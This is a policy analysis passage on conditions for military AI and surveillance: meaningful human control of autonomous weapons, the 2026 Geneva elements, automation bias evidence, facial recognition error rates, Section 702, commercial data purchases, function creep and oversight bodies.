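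Under these tests, control doesn't depend on how close someone is to the trigger. An officer who approves targets that nobody can explain may have no meaningful control, while a commander who launched a well-understood weapon an hour ago may have plenty. A weapon can also pass one test and fail the other. Whoever programmed the Zaporizhzhia drone presumably knew what it would look for, so the drone passes the tracing test. It fails the tracking test because nothing in its reported design would have made it turn away from people standing nearby. It would fail even if the operator wanted to kill them, because the test concerns moral reasons, not the operator's wishes.

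The theory still needs a way to decide whose reasons count when a minister, a commander and a programmer have different ones. The tests also do not answer Heyns and Asaro, because a sufficiently capable machine could track a commander's reasons very well without anyone considering the particular person it kills.

### The elements adopted in Geneva

On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted, by consensus, a report containing a "set of elements of an instrument". The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the elements for diplomats the following week. They describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirm that the laws of war apply to it and list related prohibitions. They also require control and human judgment, and measures to reduce risk throughout the weapon's life. People must be able to understand the weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances.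 The final elements cover responsibility and accountability.

None of this is binding. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the November 2026 review conference ended without a specific mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, quotes the description of the weapons the elements cover: combinations of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target in a way that causes death, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Sari points out that a system is covered because of what it can do, and that in a network of sensors and weapons the relevant combination may change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the description could even cover a sensor that merely might contribute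 to an autonomous attack.

Based on the description, the Zaporizhzhia drone probably counts as autonomous, at least for the purposes of the elements, because its computer chose which tank to hit. A few hours before adoption, the chair put an interpretation on the record, which a United Nations transcript preserves. It distinguishes a specific group of targets that personnel have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation, from a category within which the machine chooses. A system that chooses within a category still counts as autonomous.

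However, the description leaves out most decision-support systems, because an officer's approval counts as human intervention even when it is hasty. Maven would presumably fall under the description only as part of a combination that could attack without approval. The elements therefore barely cover the kind of targeting that armies already do on the largest scale.

The December 2025 draft gave five measures for putting human control into practice:

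1. Weapons operate under a responsible chain of command, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
2. Users can anticipate and control the effects, partly through limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements.
3. The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.
4. Users can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
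5. The weapon operates within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

Negotiators had weakened this list by the time they adopted the report. France's delegate said the limit on weapons changing their own mission parameters was missing, as were legal reviews for modified weapons. Panama regretted the loss of some practical guidance on applying human judgment and control. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The US delegate said the group had needed more time on several issues, including when to review modifications. Some measures survived, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still describes the text as a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

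States also disagreed about whether the measures were obligations. Bangladesh's delegate warned that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" could make essential safeguards optional. The ICRC wanted every measure to apply to every autonomous weapon, with details varying by case. Canada's delegate did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations. On Canada's reading, an army that limited how long a weapon operates but not where would not necessarily breach any obligation. Such flexibility may suit the variety of weapons in use, but it makes compliance hard to judge.

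### The Senate committee's version

The US Senate Armed Services Committee used more concrete terms in its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, finished on 10 June 2026. The draft keeps the Pentagon's phrase but specifies what it involves. Human operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene or terminate its operation, and take manual control through fail-safe mechanisms. Controllers must receive adequate monitoring data, and the data and logic behind target selection must be recorded. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would also write the directive's review process into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Unlike the Geneva elements, the draft covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons.

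An inspector could check most of this, including whether a weapon has a means of termination and whether targeting records exist. But many of the requirements concern what the equipment makes possible, so one operator watching 400 drones, with a working stop button for each, would arguably satisfy the rule on supervision. Much would depend on the Pentagon's operational test office, which would have to ensure that the systems work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. In its budget request for the same year, the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's funds by two-thirds, while the committee urged the department in its draft to "maximize uses" of the new technologies.

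The latest stage the Arms Control Association describes is committee approval. The provisions become law only if both chambers pass them in the same form and the president signs them, and negotiators often change or drop such provisions before then. Directive 3000.09 doesn't depend on that process, but the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

### A missile, a lost signal and a long list

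In Geneva, Singapore's delegate opposed a proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. The delegate argued that air defence leaves too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully, and that constant control seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy. A warship's last defence against missiles, for example, is often an automatic gun such as the American Phalanx, and a missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers its final two kilometres in less than seven seconds.

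The crew can still control when the gun operates, which is the most important decision, but they can make that decision badly. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. The aircraft's crew survived. Investigators concluded that an officer had given the order to fire too early, while the aircraft was still within the area that the gun could engage.

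A gun like this can satisfy all the formulas if its crew understands it and uses it briefly, in a small area, against objects that civilians rarely resemble. Directive 3000.09 also exempts from senior review some supervised defences against sudden attacks, provided they do not select people as targets. But if "meaningful" control required a person to approve each shot, navies would have to give up this gun, which is one of the easiest autonomous weapons to justify.

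A loitering munition is a harder case. It circles over an area until it finds something to attack, often while an operator watches through its camera. If jamming cuts the radio link, the munition could abort the attack, continue towards a target the operator has already approved, or select a target itself. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive prohibited the last option for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. The December draft in Geneva allowed a self-destruct mechanism instead of remote deactivation, so a munition with a 20-minute timer could meet that measure without a link. The Senate committee's requirements for supervision and intervention would be hard to meet after the link failed, unless a fail-safe ended the attack.

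Even continuing towards an approved target can be wrong. The operator's approval rests on what the camera showed at the time, which may still be accurate ten minutes later for a radar station but not for a car on a busy road. A sensible rule would make approvals expire, sooner for targets whose surroundings change quickly. If a munition becomes autonomous when it loses its link, the enemy can also end human control by jamming the signal. A commander should therefore launch such a weapon only if letting it finish the mission alone would be acceptable.

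An officer who reviews a long list of proposed targets is in the loop for every attack, yet may have less control than the captain of the warship. The Geneva elements mostly don't apply. The Pentagon's wording is easy to satisfy, because the software allows the officer to open each file and think about it, but meaningful human control is a stricter standard. An officer with 240 targets to review in a four-hour shift has one minute for each, and the approval is meaningful only if a minute is enough to find out why the software chose the target and whether that choice was right.

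### Evidence that approval can be nominal

The most detailed account of hasty approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the army had used it to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the software scored people on how likely they were to be militants, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The army had reportedly checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system was right about 90% of the time.

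One person spending 20 seconds on each name could have approved all 37,000 in about 206 hours. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, the system had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking that each target was male would have caught only the women among them.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously, so their figures are uncertain. But the army's description of its rules doesn't refute their account of what happened in practice. If they are right, Lavender is an example of formal human approval that provided very little control.

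The evidence from the 2026 Iran campaign is weaker. If a proper review takes two officers half an hour, reviewing the roughly 1,000 targets of the first day would take about 1,000 officer-hours, or one 12-hour shift for 84 officers. A large military headquarters could plausibly find that many, so the number of strikes alone is not enough to show that the approval of them was nominal.

If Maven recommended the Minab school as a target because of old information about a military complex, an officer who checked the recommendation against the same information would have found nothing wrong. More time to review it would not have helped much. The officer would have needed an independent source, such as a recent image of children in the playground.

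Experiments show that people can defer to machines even when better information is in front of them. In one of the best-known, published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked 80 students to perform a simulated flying task while monitoring gauges. Some had a computer that announced important events and recommended what to do. The researchers told them that the gauges were always right but that the computer sometimes wasn't. When the computer failed to announce an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no computer. When it recommended something wrong, its users followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

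Students in a simulator have less training than targeting officers and face much lower stakes, but professionals can make similar mistakes. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that the batteries operated largely automatically and that the army had trained their crews to trust the software.

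Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested reliance on AI in a more military setting. In a 2024 study, they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice that sometimes came from an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew more. A short introductory course could therefore make some officers trust AI too much.

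Distrusting a machine can also be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. Human control is valuable only if people can judge when to trust the machine.

### Restoring control through design, training and limits

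Defenders of human control reply that nominal approval is a fault in how armies organise the work, which they can correct. Some evidence for this comes from a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, who tested software that helped people choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some versions made users think first, for instance by asking for their own decision before showing the computer's. These users accepted fewer wrong recommendations than users who saw a recommendation with an explanation. But participants liked the most effective designs least, and staff at a busy headquarters might well switch them off.

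Explanations alone can lead people to trust a system too much. In a 2003 study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain with help from an automated detector. After seeing the detector make mistakes, students distrusted it even when it was reliable. Those who were told why it might make mistakes trusted it more, including when they shouldn't have. Armies should therefore test whether an explanation helps officers catch errors.

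The evidence on training is also mixed. In a further experiment by Skitka and colleagues, people who were taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong recommendations but still missed problems that the computer did not flag. Working in pairs didn't help, which is a concern for an army that relies on a second signature as a check. In another of the team's studies, people made fewer errors when they expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. This gives commanders a practical reason, apart from blame, to make individual officers accountable.

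An army could also test its reviewers during their normal work. Airport security agencies insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A targeting headquarters could add false targets to its list, with a reliable block against attacking them. If officers approved most of the false targets, their commander would know that the review was nominal. The army could then measure part of what makes human control "meaningful", for example by the share of errors that reviewers catch.

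The Geneva negotiators also discussed automation bias. In the United Nations transcript of that debate, Ukraine's delegate argued that states "must" reduce this bias, rather than "should" as the draft said, because doing so is part of the precautions that the law already requires in an attack. Ukraine also wanted tests to reproduce the actual circumstances of use, while the British delegate thought that simulations might not always be necessary.

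For weapons that operate without approval, most of the control has to come from limits that people set before launch. A simple model shows how much these can achieve. Suppose that *r* civilian objects that resemble the target appear in each square kilometre every hour, and that the weapon mistakes a proportion *q* of them for targets. If it searches an area *A* for a time *T*, and can attack repeatedly, the expected number of mistaken attacks is

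*r* × *A* × *T* × *q*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *r* is 0.5 and *q* is 2%. A weapon that searches 4 square kilometres for half an hour will come across one such object on average, and the expected number of mistakes is 0.02. If it searches 100 square kilometres for ten hours, it will come across 500 on average, and the expected number of mistakes is 10, even though it is equally accurate in both cases. A commander who sets tight limits on area and time can therefore have real control over the effects without watching the weapon at all.

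The model also shows why the other proposed limits matter. A cap on engagements limits the number of mistakes, and in September the ICRC joined Portugal, Ireland and Egypt in asking for it to be restored to the text. Restricting the types of target reduces *r* and *q*. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It contrasts these with a civilian bus that soldiers use temporarily, which may be a lawful target when the commander launches the weapon but no longer one when it strikes. Earlier drafts included this restriction, but negotiators removed it.

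Such limits reduce military effectiveness. A weapon that may search only a small area for half an hour will miss targets that move, and one that may attack only tanks is useless against fighters in pickup trucks. Decision-support systems involve a similar trade-off. A commander could cap the number of targets each officer reviews in an hour, but would then need more officers or have to accept fewer strikes. Careful review would also take away some of the speed that is Maven's main attraction.

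## Legal and moral conditions for surveillance

Surveillance has no single accepted condition comparable to human control over a weapon. An agency can do harm when it collects data, searches it, acts on a result, or puts stored data to a new use years later. Laws therefore usually impose several conditions together.

### The usual conditions

| Condition | What it requires | What it should prevent |
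|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Published rules on who may watch whom, and when | Officials inventing their own powers |
| Necessity | No less intrusive method would work | Surveillance for convenience |
| Proportionality | The benefit is large enough to justify the intrusion | Serious intrusions for small gains |
| Prior independent approval | A judge or other outsider agrees before the surveillance starts | Investigators acting on their own hunches |
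| Purpose limits | Officials use the data only for the reason they collected it | New uses that nobody debated |
| Retention limits | Officials delete the data after a set time | A permanent archive of people's lives |
| Notice | People find out, at least afterwards, that someone watched them | Mistakes that nobody can challenge |
| Redress | People can complain to a body that can put things right | Wrongs without a remedy |

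Necessity and proportionality are easy to confuse. If scanning every face in a railway station were the only way to catch a bicycle thief, the scan would be necessary but disproportionate. If the police were hunting a bomber whose address they already had, the same scan might be proportionate to the threat but unnecessary.

Some conditions work only alongside others. A judge cannot hold officers to a purpose that the law does not specify, and people who never learn that an agency watched them are unlikely to complain. Intelligence agencies resist notifying the people they watch because doing so would warn any spies among them. Britain partly solves this with a tribunal that hears complaints from people who suspect surveillance but cannot prove it.

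Philosophers have proposed similar conditions. In 2014 Kevin Macnish adapted the ethics of war to surveillance, and his conditions include discrimination, which means distinguishing legitimate targets from everyone else. Applied strictly, that condition would forbid mass surveillance, because it has to examine innocent people. Courts usually avoid this result by treating a brief scan of an innocent person as a small intrusion that a large public benefit can justify. Anyone who rejects that reasoning will object to bulk interception and live facial recognition no matter how good the safeguards are.

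### Safeguards at every stage of interception

In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights set conditions for bulk interception, in which an agency copies huge numbers of messages from internet cables and searches them afterwards. Campaigners and journalists brought the case after Edward Snowden's leaks. The Court divided the process into four stages:

1. The agency intercepts messages, and data about who contacted whom, and stores them briefly.
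2. Computers search this material using selectors, such as an email address.
3. Analysts examine what the search finds.
4. The agency keeps the results, uses them and may share them.

The judges thought the intrusion grows with each stage, because the agency discards most messages before anyone reads them. They therefore required "end-to-end safeguards". The agency must assess necessity and proportionality at every stage. An independent body must approve the operation at the start, and independent supervisors must monitor it and review it afterwards.

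The British system failed in three ways. A government minister approved the warrants, the warrant applications did not describe the categories of selectors, and analysts could use a selector tied to a particular person without specific approval. The Court found violations of the rights to privacy and free expression. Britain had replaced the law by then, and both the minister and a judicial commissioner must now approve such warrants.

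The judgment comes close to a complete conditional permission, but the Court never doubted that states may intercept in bulk. It also dropped two protections that apply to ordinary wiretaps, reasonable suspicion of the target and notice to the target afterwards. Requiring reasonable suspicion would have amounted to a ban, because an agency looking for unknown threats cannot name its suspects beforehand. The judges therefore adjusted the conditions to fit the practice. Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque wrote in a separate opinion that the Court had opened the gates to an electronic Big Brother in Europe.

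### The EU's ban and its exceptions

The European Union's AI Act (2024) starts from a ban. Since February 2025 its Article 5 has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places, unless they strictly need it for one of three purposes:

1. To search for missing people or for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation.
2. To prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.
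3. To find or identify a suspect in one of the serious crimes that the Act lists, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even these uses remain illegal in a member state until it passes a law allowing them. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights and limit each scan in time, place and the people it targets. A court or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, officers can start first, but they must apply for approval within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete everything. They may not make a decision that has adverse legal consequences for someone based on a match alone.

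The EU AI Act restricts live facial recognition more tightly than software that searches recorded footage, although such software can reconstruct where someone went over several weeks. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed it to ban Pride marches and let the police use facial recognition to identify people who took part anyway. Joining a banned march is a minor offence and isn't on the Act's list of crimes that can justify live identification. The police system compared still images, so whether its use breached Article 5 depended partly on how quickly the police matched them. The Act counts identification after a short delay as live, to prevent evasion, but it doesn't say how long a short delay is.

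A wider gap is that the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A police force that points a camera at a square needs a judge's approval, but an intelligence service could run the same software there without any duty under the Act. If the service passed its matches to the police for ordinary prosecutions, the purpose would no longer be exclusively national security and the Act would apply, but outsiders could object only if they knew about the transfer. The European Convention on Human Rights still binds the intelligence service, so the safeguards from *Big Brother Watch* remain relevant where Article 5 does not apply.

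### Cardiff and a British law on facial recognition

Britain has no equivalent of Article 5. The 2020 judgment in Ed Bridges's case, about the van in Cardiff, left live facial recognition lawful in principle. Bridges won on three of his five grounds. The force had left officers too much discretion, made an inadequate data protection assessment, and not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

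He lost on proportionality because the judges considered the intrusion on him negligible and thought it carried no more weight when many other people had experienced the same thing. This reasoning favours mass surveillance, because the judges weighed the benefit to the whole public against the intrusion on one man. A fair comparison would add up both the benefits and the intrusions across everyone affected, or add up neither.

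National police guidance later filled some of the gaps, but Parliament had still not passed a law on facial recognition when the Home Office opened a consultation on one in December 2025. Ministers asked which crimes should justify its use, who should approve it and whether a new regulator should supervise it. In January 2026, while the consultation was still open, the government announced that the number of facial recognition vans would rise from 10 to 50. Ministers were thus expanding the technology's use before settling the conditions for it, rather than imposing a moratorium until they had.

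### How many alerts are wrong

Accuracy looks like an easy condition to set, but percentages mislead when very few of the people in a crowd are wanted. Suppose cameras scan 10 million faces, of which 100 belong to wanted people. The software detects 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It produces

100 × 0.9 = 90 correct alerts

and

9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false ones.

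Fewer than one alert in 100 is correct, even though the software clears 99.9% of innocent people. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about nine in a million.

Real systems have done both worse and better than that. When South Wales Police used facial recognition around the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, 2,297 of its 2,470 alerts were wrong. London's Metropolitan Police reported that only 10 of its 2,077 alerts were false in the year to September 2025, when it scanned about 3.1 million faces. At that rate of roughly three false alerts per million faces, the 10 million faces would produce about 32 false alerts alongside the 90 correct ones.

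The London figures are good evidence that live facial recognition need not overwhelm the police with errors, but they depend on how many wanted people walk past. In London, about one face in 1,500 produced a correct alert, compared with one in 111,000 in the example. A force can raise that proportion by adding people wanted for lesser offences to its watchlist, but this weakens its claim that scanning the whole crowd is necessary. A longer list also creates more chances for a false match. If the chance of wrongly matching a passer-by with any one entry is one in 10 million, a list of 10,000 names gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

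The police also choose how similar two faces must be before the software reports a match. In December 2025 the Home Office published tests of the software that British police used to search stored photographs. At one setting, the software produced false matches in 5.5% of searches for Black people and 4.0% for Asian people, but only 0.04% for white people. The Guardian reported that police chiefs had ordered a stricter setting to reduce this bias, then reversed the order after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. A useful accuracy condition would therefore specify the setting and require error rates for each group, because an average can hide an error rate more than 100 times higher for some people.

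Intelligence agencies look for rarer targets, so a larger share of their alerts are false. According to leaked slides about SKYNET, an American program that looked for couriers in Pakistani phone records, one version wrongly flagged 0.18% of people while missing half the couriers. Across 55 million people, that is 99,000 people wrongly flagged. At the 0.008% rate given in the slides for an improved version, it would still be 4,400. Such an alert could justify a closer look at someone, but not an arrest or a missile strike.

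### Section 702 and the warrant dispute

American foreign-intelligence law also relies on a judge's approval, but the judge approves rules, not individual targets. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let agencies compel US phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence wrote rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching what the agencies collected. A special court could then approve the whole programme for up to a year, without having to consider any target individually. The government estimated that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

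When an American writes to one of these targets, the agencies collect that message too. The FBI can later search the collection for the American's name without a warrant. Its published count of such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose 34% to 7,413 in 2025, which intelligence officials described as a slight increase. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the FBI failed to track all its searches, so the true numbers may be higher.

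Defenders of these searches say the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds. CSIS's *Section 702* compares them to an FBI agent getting a suspect's tax returns from the tax authority, and notes that the FISA court has declined four times to treat a search as a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches. In February 2025 a federal district court disagreed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*, its ruling in *United States v. Hasbajrami* was the first to require a warrant for such searches, subject to the usual exceptions. The case then went to a federal appeals court for the second time.

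The tax comparison is weak. The government receives a tax return because a law requires that taxpayer to file it, but the FBI receives an American's email because somebody else was a target, so nobody has ever had to justify reading it. However, an agent needs evidence against a person to get a warrant, so requiring one would prevent earlier searches, such as those to find out whether a foreign spy is trying to recruit an American.

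In 2024, Congress passed a law that added safeguards to the programme but also expanded it. Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee count more than 50 reforms in the law, including stronger protections for Americans. Goitein stresses that the law also let the government compel help from a much wider range of businesses.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continued because the court had reportedly approved another year in March, and existing approvals stay valid until they run out. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that this approval ends on 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and it could hardly do that for 350,000 people.

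Supporters want to renew the lapsed law before a new Congress sits in January. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, and by mid-November negotiators had not settled whether to include it. An expiry date is a useful condition because it forces the government to justify a power again. But a president might get round it by executive order. Days before the law lapsed, two senior senators urged the administration to draft one, if necessary, to authorise surveillance that would fill the gap.

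A warrant rule would protect only Americans and others the law counts as US persons, so US agencies could still search for a Kenyan student's messages without a warrant. Tech Policy Press's *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans* adds that no binding and enforceable international commitment limits American use of AI for mass surveillance.

### Buying data without a warrant

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of someone's location records. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it extended this reasoning to shorter periods, because even a brief record could reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. Agencies argue that both rulings apply only when the government forces a company to hand over data, so they may buy similar data from brokers without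 a warrant.

Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) collects press reports on the military's data purchases. US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the armed forces bought access to a database of internet traffic that grew by over 100 billion records a day and sometimes included browsing history. The FBI told the Senate in March 2026 that it still bought location data, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026).

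The government defends these purchases by arguing that anyone can buy the data, including a foreign spy, so it would be odd to forbid only the FBI. But the US government, unlike a foreign spy, can put an American on a watchlist or in prison. The purchases also avoid most of the usual conditions on surveillance, since no judge approves them and the people in the data are not notified.

The intelligence agencies' own rules are loose. A 2024 framework set out extra protection for "sensitive" commercial data but did not specify that location data counts. Each agency decides whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' personal information and which safeguards to apply. According to *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data*, a signed policy has since replaced that framework and requires approval, safeguards and regular reports.

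In 2023 the intelligence agencies released an internal study, which found that they did not know how much commercial data they were collecting or what they did with it (Baumohl, 2023, *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*). In September 2026 they published their first public report with figures on their purchases of this data. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, argues that Congress should require the same reporting from federal law enforcement.

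In 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have closed the gap by stopping agencies from buying sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The Senate did not take it up. The Pentagon does not regard its purchases of such data as mass domestic surveillance, so a promise not to conduct mass domestic surveillance, such as the one in OpenAI's contract, offers little protection unless the contract defines the term.

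### What AI changes

Surveillance law mostly regulates collection. Limits on analysis were less necessary when analysis was expensive. In 2014 Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated that following a suspect with a team of cars cost about $275 an hour, while a GPS tracker left on the car for four weeks cost about 36 cents an hour. The expense of following people had protected them even where the law did not, because the police could not afford to follow everyone.

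AI similarly lowers the cost of analysis. Older software joined two datasets by finding a shared name or phone number. Language models can also read unsorted reports and posts, and work out who wrote something from its style and content. Just Security describes studies in which AI agents matched anonymous accounts to people's LinkedIn profiles and identified some participants in anonymized interviews. An analyst can also start from a trait instead of a person, and ask a model who in a dataset is likely to attend a protest.

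People can be singled out in a location dataset even if it contains no names. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of the people in records of 1.5 million phone users. A buyer could then get their names by purchasing another dataset. Reviewers who assessed each purchase separately would approve them all without considering the profile that the combined data creates.

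The reasoning in *Big Brother Watch* also becomes less secure. The judges treated the early stages as less intrusive because computers only filtered messages, and a person read the few that remained. If a model can summarise everyone's messages and score their political views at the second stage, the most serious intrusion may happen before an analyst opens anything. Retention limits also protect people less, because an agency could delete every location point after a year and keep the model's conclusion that a man is probably a union organiser.

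Conditions therefore have to cover how an agency uses data as well as how it obtains it. A law could require a judge's approval before anyone builds a profile of a named person, even from purchased data. It could forbid searches for people by religion or political opinion. It could also treat an inference about a person as personal data, with its own deletion date. These rules would be harder to enforce than limits on collection, because an agency can search data it already holds without outside help, whereas a wiretap requires a phone company's cooperation.

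### Do permitted uses widen over time?

Function creep is the spread of a system or its data to uses beyond the one that justified it. It is a serious objection to conditional permission because people may accept a narrow use and end up with a broad one.

In many documented cases, surveillance has spread to new uses. The EU opened its Eurodac database in 2003 to store asylum seekers' fingerprints and help determine which country should handle a claim. Since 2015, police have also been able to search it for suspects in terrorism and other serious crimes. A 2024 law added facial images and lowered the minimum age from 14 to 6. Singapore's government promised in 2020 that its COVID-19 app would be used only for contact tracing, then admitted in January 2021 that the police could obtain the data and had done so in a murder investigation. In 2008, Poole council in England used a law best known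 for fighting terrorism and serious crime to follow a family for about three weeks because officials suspected the parents of lying about their address to get a school place.

After 2001, the US Congress let investigators demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The government secretly interpreted the law to cover nearly everyone's phone records and collected them for a decade, as Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal with the Department of Defense* recounts.

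Some of these expansions are worse than others. European legislators widened Eurodac in public, and voters could object. The phone records programme grew through a legal interpretation that the public never saw, so nobody outside a small group could reconsider the original permission. Some wider uses may be justified. Most people would want the police to use the data to solve a murder, though Singapore would have been more honest if its promise had mentioned that possibility.

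Limits on surveillance sometimes hold. Germany's motorway toll system for lorries, which started in 2005, records vehicles nationwide, and the law forbids using the data for anything but tolls. Politicians later called for police access in murder cases, but the restriction survived. In Mississippi, a magistrate refused the FBI four warrants for the records of every phone near certain mobile masts, and Techdirt's *3rd party doctrine* reports that a higher judge upheld the refusal in 2026. In June 2026, the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives cancelled a contract for warrantless phone tracking after lawmakers raised concerns, according to ABC News' *ATF cancels phone tracking contract after lawmakers raise concerns* (2026).

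Other limits on surveillance were restored after scandals. A tribunal ruled against Poole council, and since 2012 English councils have needed a magistrate's approval for such covert surveillance. After Snowden exposed the phone records programme, Congress restricted it and later ended it.

These cases don't show how often function creep happens, because journalists write about broken promises far more often than about databases that officials still use as intended. The cases do disprove the claim that function creep is inevitable. They also suggest that limits last longer when someone outside the agency can refuse a request, or when a statute leaves officials little discretion.

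British police records allow a fairly direct comparison between data with deletion rules set by Parliament and data without them. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that England could not indefinitely keep the DNA profiles of unconvicted people. Parliament then set rules for deletion, and the authorities removed more than 1.7 million profiles. In 2012 the High Court ruled that the Metropolitan Police's policy of keeping photographs of unconvicted people was also unlawful. But Parliament set no similar rules for photographs, and left deletion largely to police reviews and individual requests. The police kept many of the photographs, and officers can now search them with facial recognition.

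## Public bodies that could oversee these uses

Parliament left the British police to decide which photographs to delete, so the people who wanted to keep the data also judged whether they could. An overseer would take that judgment away from them. The candidates range from committees inside the Pentagon to international inspectorates, and four tests help to compare them:

1. Independence: can the user dismiss the overseer, cut its budget or direct its work?
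2. Access: can the overseer see secret facts, including those the user would rather hide?
3. Skill: does the overseer understand the technology well enough to notice a problem?
4. Power: can the overseer stop the use, or only ask someone else to?

An oversight body's strength on one criterion doesn't make up for failure on another. For example, a judge who is allowed to read every file will still miss a fault in a targeting model if nobody on the judge's staff can interpret the test results. An overseer may also leave its powers unused, so the best evidence of its effectiveness is what it has stopped or changed.

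### Reviewers inside government

Directive 3000.09 requires three senior Pentagon officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary in charge of research at the first review and the one in charge of purchasing at the second. These officials can demand any test result and refuse approval. But they all answer to the defence secretary, and the deputy secretary can waive their review if the military need is urgent.

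No public record shows that this review has ever rejected a weapon. Reviewers may send bad designs back, engineers may fix them beforehand, or reviewers may approve every design they receive. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the Pentagon does not publish the decisions. Members of Congress can find out more easily, since a law passed in 2024 requires the Pentagon to report to them on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

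Many countries must also review whether each new weapon is legal. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States, Israel and India have not joined the protocol, though the Pentagon has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since 1974. Researchers have found regular review procedures in only a small minority of the 174 states that have joined.

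The reviewers are usually government lawyers, often in uniform, and they depend on engineers to explain what a weapon will do. That works for a new bullet, whose effects don't change after the review. But if a manufacturer updates a drone's recognition software every month, it will have run 36 versions after three years, and the lawyers may have examined only one. Decision-support systems can go entirely unreviewed, because an army may say that software that lists targets isn't a weapon. Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their reviews and they rarely do, so outsiders can't count the weapons that lawyers have blocked or altered.

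Inspectors general are more independent. They investigate waste, abuse and lawbreaking inside US departments and report to both the department's head and Congress. They can sometimes change an agency's conduct quickly. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI had used more than 700 emergency letters to get phone records without proper legal process, and the FBI banned the letters that month.

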